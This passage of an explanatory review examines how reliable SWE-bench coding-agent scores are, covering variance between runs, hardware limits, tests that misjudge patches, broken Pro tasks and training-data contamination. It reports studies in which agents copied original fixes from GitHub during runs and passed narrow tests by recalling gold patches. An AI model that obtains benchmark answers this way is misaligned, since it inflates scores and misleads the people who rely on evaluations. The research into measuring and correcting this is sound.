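In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiments, the standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points, depending on the agent. The gap between the best and worst of ten runs was 2.2 to 6.0 points. Devstral-2, for example, scored between 61.8% and 65.0% in the minimal scaffold. Setting the temperature to 0 did not make the scores steadier, and it lowered DeepSWE-preview's average in that scaffold from 31.4% to 20.4%.

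None of these agents averaged above 65%, and scores can vary less between runs when an agent solves nearly every task. If tasks succeed or fail independently, an agent that averages 97% on 500 tasks has a standard deviation between runs of at most about 0.8 points.

An agent's average score can stay steady even when the tasks it solves change a lot from run to run. In 2024, Yang and colleagues ran SWE-agent with GPT-4 six times on the 300 Lite tasks. Its score stayed between 17.3% and 18.7%, yet it solved 32.7% of the tasks at least once. Average scores usually vary more on smaller sets of tasks. *SWE-Doctor* (2026) ran three agents five times on 50 SWE-bench Pro issues and found standard deviations of 2.0 to 3.4 points.

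Repeated runs reduce this noise, but detecting small improvements takes many of them. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, an 80% chance of detecting a two-point improvement requires 9 full runs of each agent, and a one-point improvement requires 36. Even 36 runs would only show which agent is better on those 500 tasks, because repeating the runs doesn't add new tasks.

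On the final Verified leaderboard from Vals AI, Claude Opus 5 failed 15 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol failed 19. This gap is only weak evidence that Opus is better, even though both models faced the same tasks, which removes some of the uncertainty. The evidence would be strongest if Sol had failed the same 15 tasks as Opus and four more. But if the models were equally good, each task that only one of them solved would be equally likely to have been solved by either, and the same model would solve all four by chance one time in eight.

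Single runs can also rank models in the wrong order when the differences between them are larger. In Mehta's question-answering experiment, average scores ranged from 72% to 82%, and 29.3% of single-run evaluations got the order wrong.

### How computing resources change scores

The computer an agent works on can also affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested this mainly on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out through the command line. Each task comes with a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic ran the same Claude model in the same scaffold under six settings, from exactly the recommended amounts to no limit. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting.

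Under the strictest setting, the system stopped any task that exceeded its memory limit even briefly, and infrastructure errors ended 5.8% of tasks. Tripling the resources cut this to 2.1%, but the score barely changed because most of those runs would have failed anyway. With still more resources, errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points while the score rose by almost 4, because agents could now use methods that need a lot of memory. In one statistics task, some models started by installing several large software packages and ran out of memory before writing any of the solution, while others wrote the mathematics themselves and needed far less memory.

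The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and found that five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Fixing a bug usually takes less memory than doing a Terminal-Bench task. Averaging many runs reduces random variation but not this difference, because every run with more memory has the same advantage.

Other parts of the setup also affect scores. After Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, task environments and token limits in February 2026, models' scores on Verified improved significantly. Anthropic's staff have noticed that scores vary with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when many people are using it, but they have not measured this.

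Anthropic advises skepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the setups are documented and match. That advice is sensible for scores in the middle of the range, but probably too cautious near the top of Verified. A model at 94% fails twice as many tasks as one at 97%, and chance and memory are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

### How much the cost varies

Bai and colleagues ran each task four times. The most expensive run of a task typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, but in the extreme case it used 30 times as many tokens. The tasks that used the most tokens on average also varied the most between runs, which makes their cost the hardest to predict.

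In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 ten times on each version of 33 tasks. To keep unusual runs from distorting their averages, they dropped the 9.7% of runs that were more than 50% above or below the median for the same task. That makes sense for comparing averages, but someone who pays for an agent also pays for the unusual runs.

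### Reliability as more than a success rate

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats variation between runs as one aspect of reliability. It draws on fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers assess how a system fails as well as how often. The paper divides reliability into four parts, with twelve metrics in total. A SWE-bench score from one run per task gives little information about any of them.

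| Part | What it covers | What one SWE-bench score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether results, actions and costs stay similar on repeated runs | Almost nothing without repeated runs |
| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with tool faults, changed formats and reworded instructions | Nothing, since each task has one wording and one setup |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results | Nothing, since the grader ignores confidence |
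| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm results | Only whether the patch breaks behavior that the tests cover |

The researchers measure how consistent results are by averaging (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the success rate on each task. Agent A scores 1, the maximum, and agent B scores 0.36. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the metric is useful only alongside the success rate.

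Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA and τ-bench rather than SWE-bench. GAIA is a set of 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files, and τ-bench simulates customer service. They kept only 26 of τ-bench's airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each model attempted every task five times under normal conditions. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, changed the format of the tools and their data, or made tools fail at random.

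Success rates rose steadily over those two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Newer models broke fewer rules and estimated their overall success rate more accurately, but they were hardly more consistent. On GAIA, they were also no better at identifying which tasks they had failed. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

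This is good evidence that reliability doesn't automatically improve as fast as capability, but it may not apply equally to coding. One of the two benchmarks had only 26 tasks, each benchmark used a single scaffold, and the newest models tested were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. A coding agent can run tests and correct itself, which might make its results more consistent than a web-search agent's.

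Agreement between runs may help predict whether an agent's answer is right. In Mehta's experiment, it separated right answers from wrong ones better than the models' stated confidence, which was close to useless. When three runs gave the same answer, three of the four models were right 87% to 88% of the time, compared with 74% to 82% for a single run. The fourth, Gemini 3 Pro, hardly improved. Agreement is harder to check for software because two correct patches can look completely different, and it can't reveal a mistake that the agent makes every time.

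Near the top of the scale, a high average score partly removes the need to measure reliability separately. If an agent averages 97% on Verified, its pass^4 must be at least 0.97⁴, or about 89%, however its failures are distributed. The score alone therefore shows that the agent is fairly consistent on these tasks.

In *New Paper*, a plain-language account of an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that very high accuracy would settle the matter, but they put the threshold for unsupervised, high-stakes work at 99.9% to 99.999%. Verified, with 500 tasks, is too small to confirm even 99.9%. An agent with that success rate would fail one task every two runs on average, and one that fails three times as often would still get a perfect score in more than a fifth of its runs.

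## When the tests misjudge a patch

A resolve rate counts patches that pass the tests, which is not the same as counting patches that fix the bug. Correct patches sometimes fail, which lowers the score, and wrong ones sometimes pass, which raises it. These errors don't necessarily cancel out, because a model can gain more from the second than it loses from the first.

Both errors happen because SWE-bench takes its tests from pull requests. A developer who adds a test to a pull request already has a fix and wants to confirm that it works. The test may call a function that the fix introduced, or compare an error message word for word, because the developer knows what the new code does. The developer also has little reason to test for mistakes that the fix doesn't make. This does little harm in the original project, where the maintainers also read the code, but SWE-bench applies the same tests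 to patches that nobody reads.

### Correct patches that fail

The Verified task pylint-4551 concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of the classes in a Python program. A user complained that the diagrams ignored type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developer who fixed this wrote a helper function, and the new tests import it by its name, `get_annotation`, which doesn't appear in the issue. An agent that gives its function another name can produce correct diagrams and still fail every test in the file, because Python stops loading the test file when it can't find `get_annotation`.

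OpenAI calls tests like these narrow, because they require implementation details that the issue leaves open. Wide tests check behavior that the issue doesn't describe. For example, sympy-18199 concerns a function that solves equations such as x⁵ = 289 when only the remainder after division by 17 matters. Since 289 is 17 × 17, its remainder is 0, so x = 0 is a solution, and the issue reports that the function misses it. The original pull request also fixed two other issues with the same function, and its tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often added the missing solution correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

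A patch can fail because of a tiny detail that the task doesn't state. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes a Django task about a login form whose HTML no longer included the maximum length of a username. The test checks that the code stores this length as the number 255. A patch that stores the text "255" fails, although the resulting web page is identical.

A test can even contradict the issue. In pylint-4661, a user asked for pylint to stop keeping its data in a hidden folder in the home directory and to follow a standard that puts such data in `~/.local/share`. But the test accepts only the folder for temporary cache files. None of the 30 best submissions to the Verified leaderboard passed the test.

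### How many Verified tasks have such tests

In 2024, OpenAI hired developers to keep tasks whose tests misjudge patches out of SWE-bench Verified, and the SWE-bench team describes the set's tests as correct. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 Verified tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem the reviewers found.

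The audit found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. Narrow tests affected 35.5% of the 138, wide tests 18.8%, and other problems 5.1%.

The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to Verified as a whole, because the audit covered tasks that a strong model often failed, and broken tests are one reason for failing. But 16% may be too low for the whole set, because OpenAI did not audit the tasks that o3 solved reliably. A model can consistently pass a narrow test if the most obvious choice is the one the test checks. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that only 5% to 10% of tasks were flawed.

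Aggarwal and Hu checked all 500 tasks. They gave two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each issue and its fail-to-pass tests, but not the gold patch, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They flagged a task only if both models answered no. They tested this method on 206 tasks that earlier human reviews and agents' results had shown to be fair or unfair. It flagged 89% of the unfair tasks and 4% of the fair ones. On the full benchmarks, it flagged 23% of Verified and 35% of the public Pro tasks.

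These flags are only two models' judgments, so Aggarwal and Hu also had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests of the flagged Verified tasks as little as possible. Each loosened set of tests still had to reject the unfixed code and accept both the gold patch and the agents' patches that had passed before. The researchers then regraded 2,186 patches that came from the top 30 submissions and had failed only the fail-to-pass tests, and 61% now passed.

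Loosening any test lets more patches through, including wrong ones. As a control, Aggarwal and Hu had the model loosen the tests for 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches then passed. Most of these came from five tasks. The researchers read some of the patches for those five, and in four tasks the patches fixed the reported case but missed a related one. Some of the 61% are therefore probably wrong too. But the gap between 61% and 29% is good evidence that many of the flagged tests reject working fixes.

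### Broken tasks in Pro

SWE-bench Pro gives agents a list of requirements so that they don't have to guess what the tests check. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that many of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken anyway. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, and these went through two reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task with access to its code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public tasks. In the other, five software engineers examined each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%.

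Narrow and wide tests were again among the main problems, although OpenAI now calls them "overly strict tests" and "underspecified prompts". Some task descriptions were misleading. The Decoder cites an OpenLibrary task from the audit whose description specifies one space, while the hidden test checks for two. OpenAI also found low-coverage tests, which check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix can pass. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro because of these findings.

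### How a model can score 80% when 30% of the tasks are broken

The best score on Pro at the time of the audit was 80.3%, or 587 of the 731 tasks. If no model could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would have been 66% to 73%, depending on which review is right. The best model must therefore have passed many of the tasks that OpenAI considers broken. The table shows the smallest number of broken tasks it could have passed, which assumes that it passed every sound task.

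| | Agents' review | Engineers' review |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Sound tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Broken tasks the model must have passed | 56 | 105 |
| Points these add to its score | 7.7 | 14.4 |
| Broken tasks with low-coverage tests | 30 | 69 |
| Passes that low coverage cannot explain | 26 | 36 |

Low-coverage tests explain part of this, since they make a task easier to pass. But even if the model passed every task with such tests, it must also have passed at least 26 of the other 170 broken tasks by the agents' count, or 36 of the other 180 by the engineers' count. These minimums assume that it passed every sound task. Few models do, so the true numbers are probably higher. If it passed 95% of the sound tasks, it passed about a third of those other broken tasks.

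Even an honest agent could plausibly pass a third of the broken tasks, because some of them aren't impossible. A narrow test rejects many correct patches but accepts those that match the original developer's choice. An agent can guess that choice or infer it from the repository, for example by wording a new error message like the existing ones. On Verified, the top 30 submissions passed an average of 31% of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged, compared with 88% of the others.

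An agent may also remember the original fix from its training or find it online during the run. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report that one leading model copied fixes from GitHub on 351 of the Pro tasks it solved, and that it solved only 237 of these once they blocked access to the site. The 114 tasks it no longer solved make up 15.6% of the benchmark, slightly more than the larger of the two gaps in the table, though nobody has reported how many of them were broken.

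Claude Opus 5 fails only 15 of the 500 tasks in Verified, so by the same calculation it must pass at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI described as extremely difficult or impossible for any model or human. It must also pass at least 102 of the 117 tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged, or 87%. Their 31% average came from submissions made by the end of February 2026. Newer models either have become much better at inferring what the original developers chose or remember it. Aggarwal and Hu suggest asking models to supply the unstated details from the issue alone, with and without access to the repository, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

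### Wrong patches that pass

The tests can also accept faulty patches. In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) examined 251 patches that had passed every test on the full benchmark. Some gave wrong results, some changed different files from the gold patch, and some handled only part of the problem.

One such case comes from seaborn, a library for statistical charts, where the task was to make a curve-fitting function handle missing values in its two inputs, x and y. The original test covers only data with missing values in both. An agent built by IBM wrote a patch that removes the missing values from x and y separately, then raises an error if the two lists have different lengths. The patch passed the test, but it fails when only x has a missing value.

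Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, found this mistake by having GPT-4o write extra tests and comparing the agents' patches with the gold patch. They identified 26 Verified tasks with insufficient tests, and 92 of the 584 passing patches for those tasks were wrong. They also found errors in the program that reads the test results. In one Django task, it treated the comment "Regression for #9362" as a test name. Together, the two problems let 169 wrong patches pass on Verified.

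The grader runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so a patch can pass while breaking behavior that other files test. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) reports that 7.8% of passing patches from three agents failed when run against all of the project's tests.

They then built PatchDiff, a tool that uses a language model to write tests that give different results for an agent's patch and the gold patch. It found differences in 29.6% of passing patches. A difference isn't always a mistake, since the issue may allow both behaviors. The researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly wrong. Combining this with the earlier failures, they estimate that 11% of passing patches are wrong, and that counting them as correct raises the agents' scores by about 6 percentage points.

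In one of these cases, SymPy raised an error when creating a point with whole-number coordinates, wrongly reporting that they were imaginary. This happened only when automatic simplification was off, and the agent's patch skipped the check for imaginary numbers in that situation. The error disappeared, but SymPy would now accept points that actually have imaginary coordinates.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to UTBoost, gives the highest estimate. Its system writes tests for code that the gold patch affects but the existing tests never run. A language model then writes deliberately wrong patches that still pass, and the system adds tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 19.8% of the passing patches from the top 30 agents (2,184 of 11,041). UTBoost's tests had rejected only 105 of the same patches. The average score fell by 14.6 points. The leading agent's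 score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. The new best score was 65.4%.

Stronger tests can also be unfair. The researchers found by hand that their system had written tests tied to details of the gold patch for 53 of the 500 tasks, and corrected them. Leaving those tasks unchanged instead would reduce the average drop to 11.2 points. Some of the remaining tests are also debatable. The paper's main example is a Django task about passing a database password to another program. The new test uses a password stored as a number, which 25 patches can't handle. The issue, as the paper summarizes it, doesn't mention such passwords, so a developer could reasonably call this a wide test.

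The SWE-ABS team regraded patches from several of the same leading submissions as Aggarwal and Hu. One submission, which combined the scaffold TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, officially resolved 78.8% of Verified. Its score would be 87.8% if every patch that passed the loosened tests counted, and 62.2% with the stronger tests. Applying both corrections gives about 71%, if the newly accepted patches would also pass the stronger tests.

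According to VentureBeat, the company Datacurve audited SWE-bench Pro in May 2026 by drawing 30 tasks at random, running 10 model configurations three times on each, and having a language model judge the patches. It found that Pro's tests rejected correct patches 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. Thirty tasks is a small sample, and Datacurve was promoting its own benchmark, DeepSWE, for which it reported error rates of 1.1% and 0.3%. *Veritas* (2026) later audited several newer benchmarks, including DeepSWE, and found errors in both directions, with wrong answers accepted more often than correct ones were rejected.

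### Passing patches that maintainers would not merge

A patch can fix the bug and still not be good enough for the project. METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review patches for 95 Verified tasks. The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each one.

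The maintainers also reviewed 47 gold patches and accepted only 68%, although their own projects had merged all of them. METR therefore measured the models against 68% instead of 100%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing patches. On average, the models scored 24 points lower by the maintainers' standard than by the tests.

Some of the rejected patches did not solve the reported problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Claude Opus 4's share of acceptable patches was barely higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but on many tasks where Sonnet's patches had failed the tests, Opus's failed only on code quality. GPT-5 had more trouble with code quality than Anthropic's models did.

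METR does not conclude that the models could not have written acceptable patches. The human patches had usually gone through rounds of feedback before the projects merged them, while the models had one attempt and no feedback. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The maintainers also rejected a third of the gold patches, which shows how much these decisions depend on personal judgment. Newer models may do better.

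The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches, from 27 tasks, that had failed the tests. They found a patch worth merging for only one of the tasks. This seems to conflict with Aggarwal and Hu's finding that most failed patches on flagged tasks pass once the tests are fairer. The results differ partly because the maintainers applied a higher standard, since a patch that works but fails a narrow test may still be too clumsy to merge. METR's sample also wasn't limited to tasks with suspicious tests, and it was so small that one task in 27 is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%.

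### How Pro's makers repaired it

Scale AI, which made Pro, released a repaired version of it with Reflection AI in October 2026. Dan and colleagues used AI agents to look for problems in all 731 public tasks, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking the reported problems. The team repaired 391 tasks and removed 89, leaving 642.

| Main problem | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Tests check something the task never states | 119 | 22 |
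| Task contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 |
| Task gives away part of the solution or tests | 18 | 4 |
| Faulty grading program or environment | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The total of 480 is about twice OpenAI's count, largely because it includes problems with the grading program. For example, a correct patch for one task in the flipt project also had to update a sample settings file. The hidden tests edited the same file, and the old grader failed the patch because it could not combine the two edits. Failures of this kind affected 44 runs by Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3.

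When a test checked something the task description left out, the engineers usually changed the description rather than the test. One task in vuls, a security scanner, told agents to use an application's folder name if they could not read its real name. They reported `Sample.app`, but the test checked for `Sample`. The engineers added a sentence telling agents to drop the `.app` ending, and all five systems they then tried solved the task, which none had solved before. To check such repairs, a second engineer who had seen neither the original description nor the reference solution wrote a fix from the new text. The team released the repair only if that fix passed.

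Claude Opus 5 resolves 99.4% of the repaired benchmark, and at least one system solves every task. This is strong evidence that the remaining tests accept correct solutions, but it doesn't show that they reject wrong ones. The engineers removed most tasks whose tests checked too little, but wrote almost no new tests. When the SWE-ABS team strengthened the tests for 150 of the original Pro tasks, scores fell by an average of 16.5 points, slightly more than on Verified. The near-perfect scores on the repaired version may therefore be too high.

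### Whether flawed tests can still rank models

A benchmark can show which of two models is better even if some of its tasks are broken. Suppose 20% of the tasks are broken and neither model passes any of them. A model that solves 90% of the sound tasks scores 72%, and one that solves 80% of them scores 64%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 8, but the order is still right. METR likewise says it isn't claiming that benchmarks carry no signal. But the order can change if the errors favor one model. If the weaker model has memorized the answers to half of the broken tasks and passes them, it scores 74% and ranks first.

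Correcting the tests changes many positions on the leaderboard but keeps much of the overall order. After UTBoost's corrections to Verified, the old and new positions of the top 30 agents had a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 would mean no change. With the stronger tests in SWE-ABS, the correlation was 0.82. When Aggarwal and Hu loosened the tests, it was about 0.87. Their 30 submissions all scored between 70.6% and 79.2%, so small corrections were enough to reorder them. For example, GPT-5.2 with mini-SWE-agent would gain 60 tasks and rise from 23rd place to 14th, while the agent JoyCode would gain only 33 and fall from 14th to 24th.

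Flawed tests cannot explain the rise from 2% to 97%, and they are unlikely to reverse a 20-point gap between two models. But they could determine the order of the top models on Verified. First and third place on the final leaderboard differ by four tasks, and OpenAI found flaws in about 82 tasks. Dan and colleagues say that even on the repaired version of Pro, small differences between the strongest systems don't reflect differences in capability.

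Outsiders can't tell which models gained most from the flaws OpenAI found. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published the findings of its two audits but not the labels for individual tasks. With those labels, anyone could recalculate a model's score on the sound tasks and count the broken ones it passed, instead of working out only the minimum number it must have passed. Aggarwal and Hu have released the data behind their flags, and Dan and colleagues have released the repaired tasks along with every system's result on each one.

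Ganhotra proposes a general rule: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Whoever publishes a score would also say how people reviewed the tasks, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, and how they guarded against leaked answers. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, they would report a separate score for it. Ganhotra wants the same rule for companies' private benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on an internal test called Expert-SWE without describing the tasks or how it had checked them.

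## Answers remembered from training

A model trained on the fix can pass a test that requires an unstated function name. Such training is plausible for SWE-bench because its problems come from public projects whose fixes were online before most of today's models existed. Researchers use the term "contamination" when training data includes benchmark problems or their solutions.

### How solutions enter the training data

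AI companies train models on collections of public code, and they prefer recent copies of each project so that models learn current practice. A recent copy of Django contains the repairs from years of earlier pull requests, except any since rewritten. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) searched for SWE-bench Verified in The Stack v2, a public training collection from September 2023 with about 7.5 million Python repositories. The collection contains all 12 of the benchmark's projects and 78.9% of its gold patches.

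The same information also appears in the issue, discussion and pull request on GitHub, and in the project's release notes, which list new features. The benchmark is online too, with each issue next to its gold patch. OpenAI recommends that benchmark makers protect their files with passwords, and that developers filter out documents containing a canary string, a unique marker placed in benchmark files. Neither measure removes the original projects from the training data.

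A model that can recite the gold patch already has the answer. One that only knows a later version of the project may still know the names of functions and settings that the old code lacks, which the tests often check. Ordinary familiarity with a project helps less, since the model may know where the login code is but not what is wrong with it. A developer who has used Django for years has the same advantage, which is not considered cheating.

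### OpenAI's probe

For its February 2026 article, OpenAI built an automated test for contamination. GPT-5 received the ID, issue, gold patch and tests of each Verified task, then questioned another model about the task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 could change its question, the other model's general instructions, or the opening words of that model's answer.

After each turn, a judge model rated how much new, task-specific information the answer contained, on a scale from "none" to "strong". GPT-5 used the earlier answers to adjust its approach. GPT-5 knew the solution and could have given it away in a question, so another judge checked the strong cases for leaked hints. OpenAI's staff then read the examples the company published.

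Gemini 3 Flash produced the most convincing example of an answer remembered from training. The prompt contained only the ID of a Django task and a request for its text and gold patch. Gemini described the bug, which involved stray line breaks in usernames, and wrote out the two-line patch with the correct file and line numbers, none of which it could have worked out from the prompt.

GPT-5.2 received a task ID and part of a sentence saying that Django shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It named the right file and method, and wrote the gold patch's condition, `if username is None or password is None`. OpenAI describes this as the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 put the condition a few lines too early. Django first checks whether the username arrived under another name, such as an email address, and GPT-5.2's version would reject the login before that check.

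Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from the astronomy library Astropy word for word, along with the four lines of code below it. The gold patch deletes these lines, so the model may have memorized the old code rather than the fix. An agent working on the task would have the same lines in its copy of the repository.

OpenAI concludes that all the models it tested had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. The examples support this, most clearly for Gemini, but OpenAI did not publish how many tasks showed strong contamination for each model.

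In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted such cases in a similar exercise. They gave each model a task's ID and a small part of the issue, then revealed more of the issue round by round. Human judges looked for correct details that the prompt had not yet contained. Every model showed some recall on more than 65% of Verified tasks, and on more than 18% it recalled details of the patch or the tests. The 65% includes correct file and function names, which a model can sometimes guess from an issue. It is hard to know how much of either figure is guessing without the same exercise on new tasks.

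### Why narrow tests reward memory

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 Verified tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a reference to an `edit_only` parameter "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" and a comment that the code it was given might predate the change. Django did introduce the parameter in version 4.1.

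GPT-5.2 supplied the name that the tests required from remembered information about a later version of Django, probably from the release notes, rather than by reciting a patch. Its uncertainty about the version number suggests that the memory was vague, but a vague memory is enough when the missing detail is a single word.

Contamination therefore raises scores most on tasks with the least fair tests. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of fixing a bug correctly, but only a 10% chance of choosing the function name used in the gold patch. Under a fair test, it passes 90% of the time, so remembering the patch can add at most 10 points. If the test requires that name, the model passes only 9% of the time, and remembering the patch can add 91 points.

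If all the Verified tasks that OpenAI found seriously flawed (about 16%) had tests like this one, and the model remembered half of the benchmark's gold patches, remembering them would add 7.3 points to its overall score from the flawed tasks and 4.2 from the others. Repairing the tests would therefore remove much of the benefit of contamination, even with the same training data.

### Finding the file without seeing the code

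In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) tested for contamination by giving ten models the name of a project and the text of an issue, then asking which file the fix would change. The models could not see the code or a list of files. The researchers repeated the test on other SWE-bench tasks, on newer issues from the same projects, and on issues from seven other popular projects, including NumPy and PyTorch.

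| Source of the issues | OpenAI's o3 | Average of the ten models |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 67% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 69% | 64% |
| Newer issues from the same projects | 59% | 50% |
| Seven other projects | 55% | 50% |

Some issues mention the file they concern, but removing these did not change the pattern. On the rest, o3 found the file in 70% of Verified tasks, 50% of the newer issues and 47% of the issues from other projects.

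Liang and colleagues conclude that models have memorized particular tasks and are also biased toward the benchmark's projects. Their results support the first claim better than the second. On average, the models did no better on newer issues from those projects than on issues from other projects, so knowing the projects gave them no visible advantage on new issues.

Even the first claim has other possible explanations. OpenAI's reviewers kept tasks with clear descriptions in Verified, and a clear description makes the file easier to guess. This could explain the small gap between Verified and the rest of SWE-bench, but not the larger drop on newer issues. That drop may occur because newer issues concern files that did not exist when the models were trained, or bugs that are harder to locate.

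File names alone are also often enough to identify the faulty file. In *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization*, Chen, Lao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to pick the faulty file from a list of 100. It chose correctly for 55.7% of issues when it saw only the file names, and a version that also saw each file's opening lines reached 57.0%. When the researchers replaced the names with meaningless codes, the names-only model's accuracy fell to 0.3%. A model that knows how Django arranges its folders could therefore often name the right file without remembering the issue or its fix.

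In a second test, Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that the gold patch changes and asked models to rewrite them from the issue and the rest of the file. Claude 4 Opus's rewrites overlapped most with the human code. On Verified, 34.9% of their five-token sequences also appeared in the human code, compared with 18.2% on newer issues and 13.9% on other projects.

A repair usually leaves most of a function unchanged, so a high overlap could come from memory of the old code. The researchers therefore compared each answer with the faulty version too. On Verified, the Claude models' answers were slightly closer to the repaired functions than to the faulty ones. On newer issues, the answers of six of the eight models were closer to the faulty versions. The models had the issue text in both cases, so this difference is better evidence than overlap alone that they had seen the older fixes,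 though the gaps were only a few points.

### How many points memory adds

If a model can recite a task's fix from memory, it saw the fix in training, but that doesn't show how many tasks it would fail if it hadn't seen the fixes. A model that can recite a two-line patch might also be able to find the bug in a few turns. Seeing a fix in training doesn't guarantee success either. Wu and colleagues identified 30 Verified tasks that ten leading agents all failed, although the fixes were probably in their models' training data. The most common reason, in 16 of the 30, was that the agents looked for the bug in the wrong place.

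To estimate how much remembered answers affect scores, Wu and colleagues looked for tasks whose fixes a model had probably not seen. They first tested whether the model knew a project by giving it the start of distinctive passages and checking whether it could supply the unusual word that came next. They then checked the project's public history to see whether the fix was still in the code at the model's training cutoff. If later changes had removed the fix by then, the model would not have seen it in a recent copy of the project.

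For the leading agents that used Claude 4 models, this left 174 of the 500 tasks. The ten best submissions scored 5.2% to 11.8% lower on the remaining tasks, relative to their original scores. But the smaller set is also harder, because it keeps 25 of the 42 tasks that should take a developer one to four hours and only 57 of the 194 that should take less than 15 minutes. The table shows the submissions with the smallest and largest relative drops, first as reported and then with each difficulty group given its original weight.

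| Submission | All 500 tasks | 174 remaining tasks | 174 tasks, original difficulty mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 74.7% | 77.6% |
| OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet | 70.4% | 62.1% | 65.1% |

The difference in difficulty accounts for about 70% of the first drop and a little over a third of the second. That leaves 1.2 points for the first submission and 5.3 for the second, and contamination may not explain all of it. Developers are more likely to rewrite code that is complicated or badly designed, so the remaining tasks may be harder in ways that the time estimates don't reflect.

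The relative drop also shrank over time, from 42.5% for models from 2023 to 5.2% for those from 2025. This seems to contradict OpenAI's view that rising Verified scores increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark. Wu and colleagues interpret the shrinking drop as a sign that newer models generalize better. However, their method only detects fixes that survive in the project's code. A newer model could have learned the removed fixes from old pull requests or copies of the benchmark. Both groups of tasks would then be contaminated, and the difference between them would disappear.

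### Disguising the projects

Chen, Yang and colleagues disguised the code instead. Their system rewords the issue, renames the project's files, classes and functions, reorders definitions, and rewrites code near the bug without changing what it does. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. The agent works with the new names while the system translates its commands, so the bug and the tests stay the same. These are the results with mini-SWE-agent. Gemini ran only on the 300 tasks that showed the strongest signs of recall.

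| Model | Original score | Disguised score | Original actions | Disguised actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 20 | 33 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 46 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 51 | 92 |

The agents did much less work when the code was familiar. For the two models the researchers analyzed, more than 80% of the extra actions taken with disguised names went into exploring the code. On one Django task, the agent needed 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the disguised ones, but submitted the same patch both times. A run on Verified may therefore be much shorter than a run on a similar bug in a project the model has never seen.

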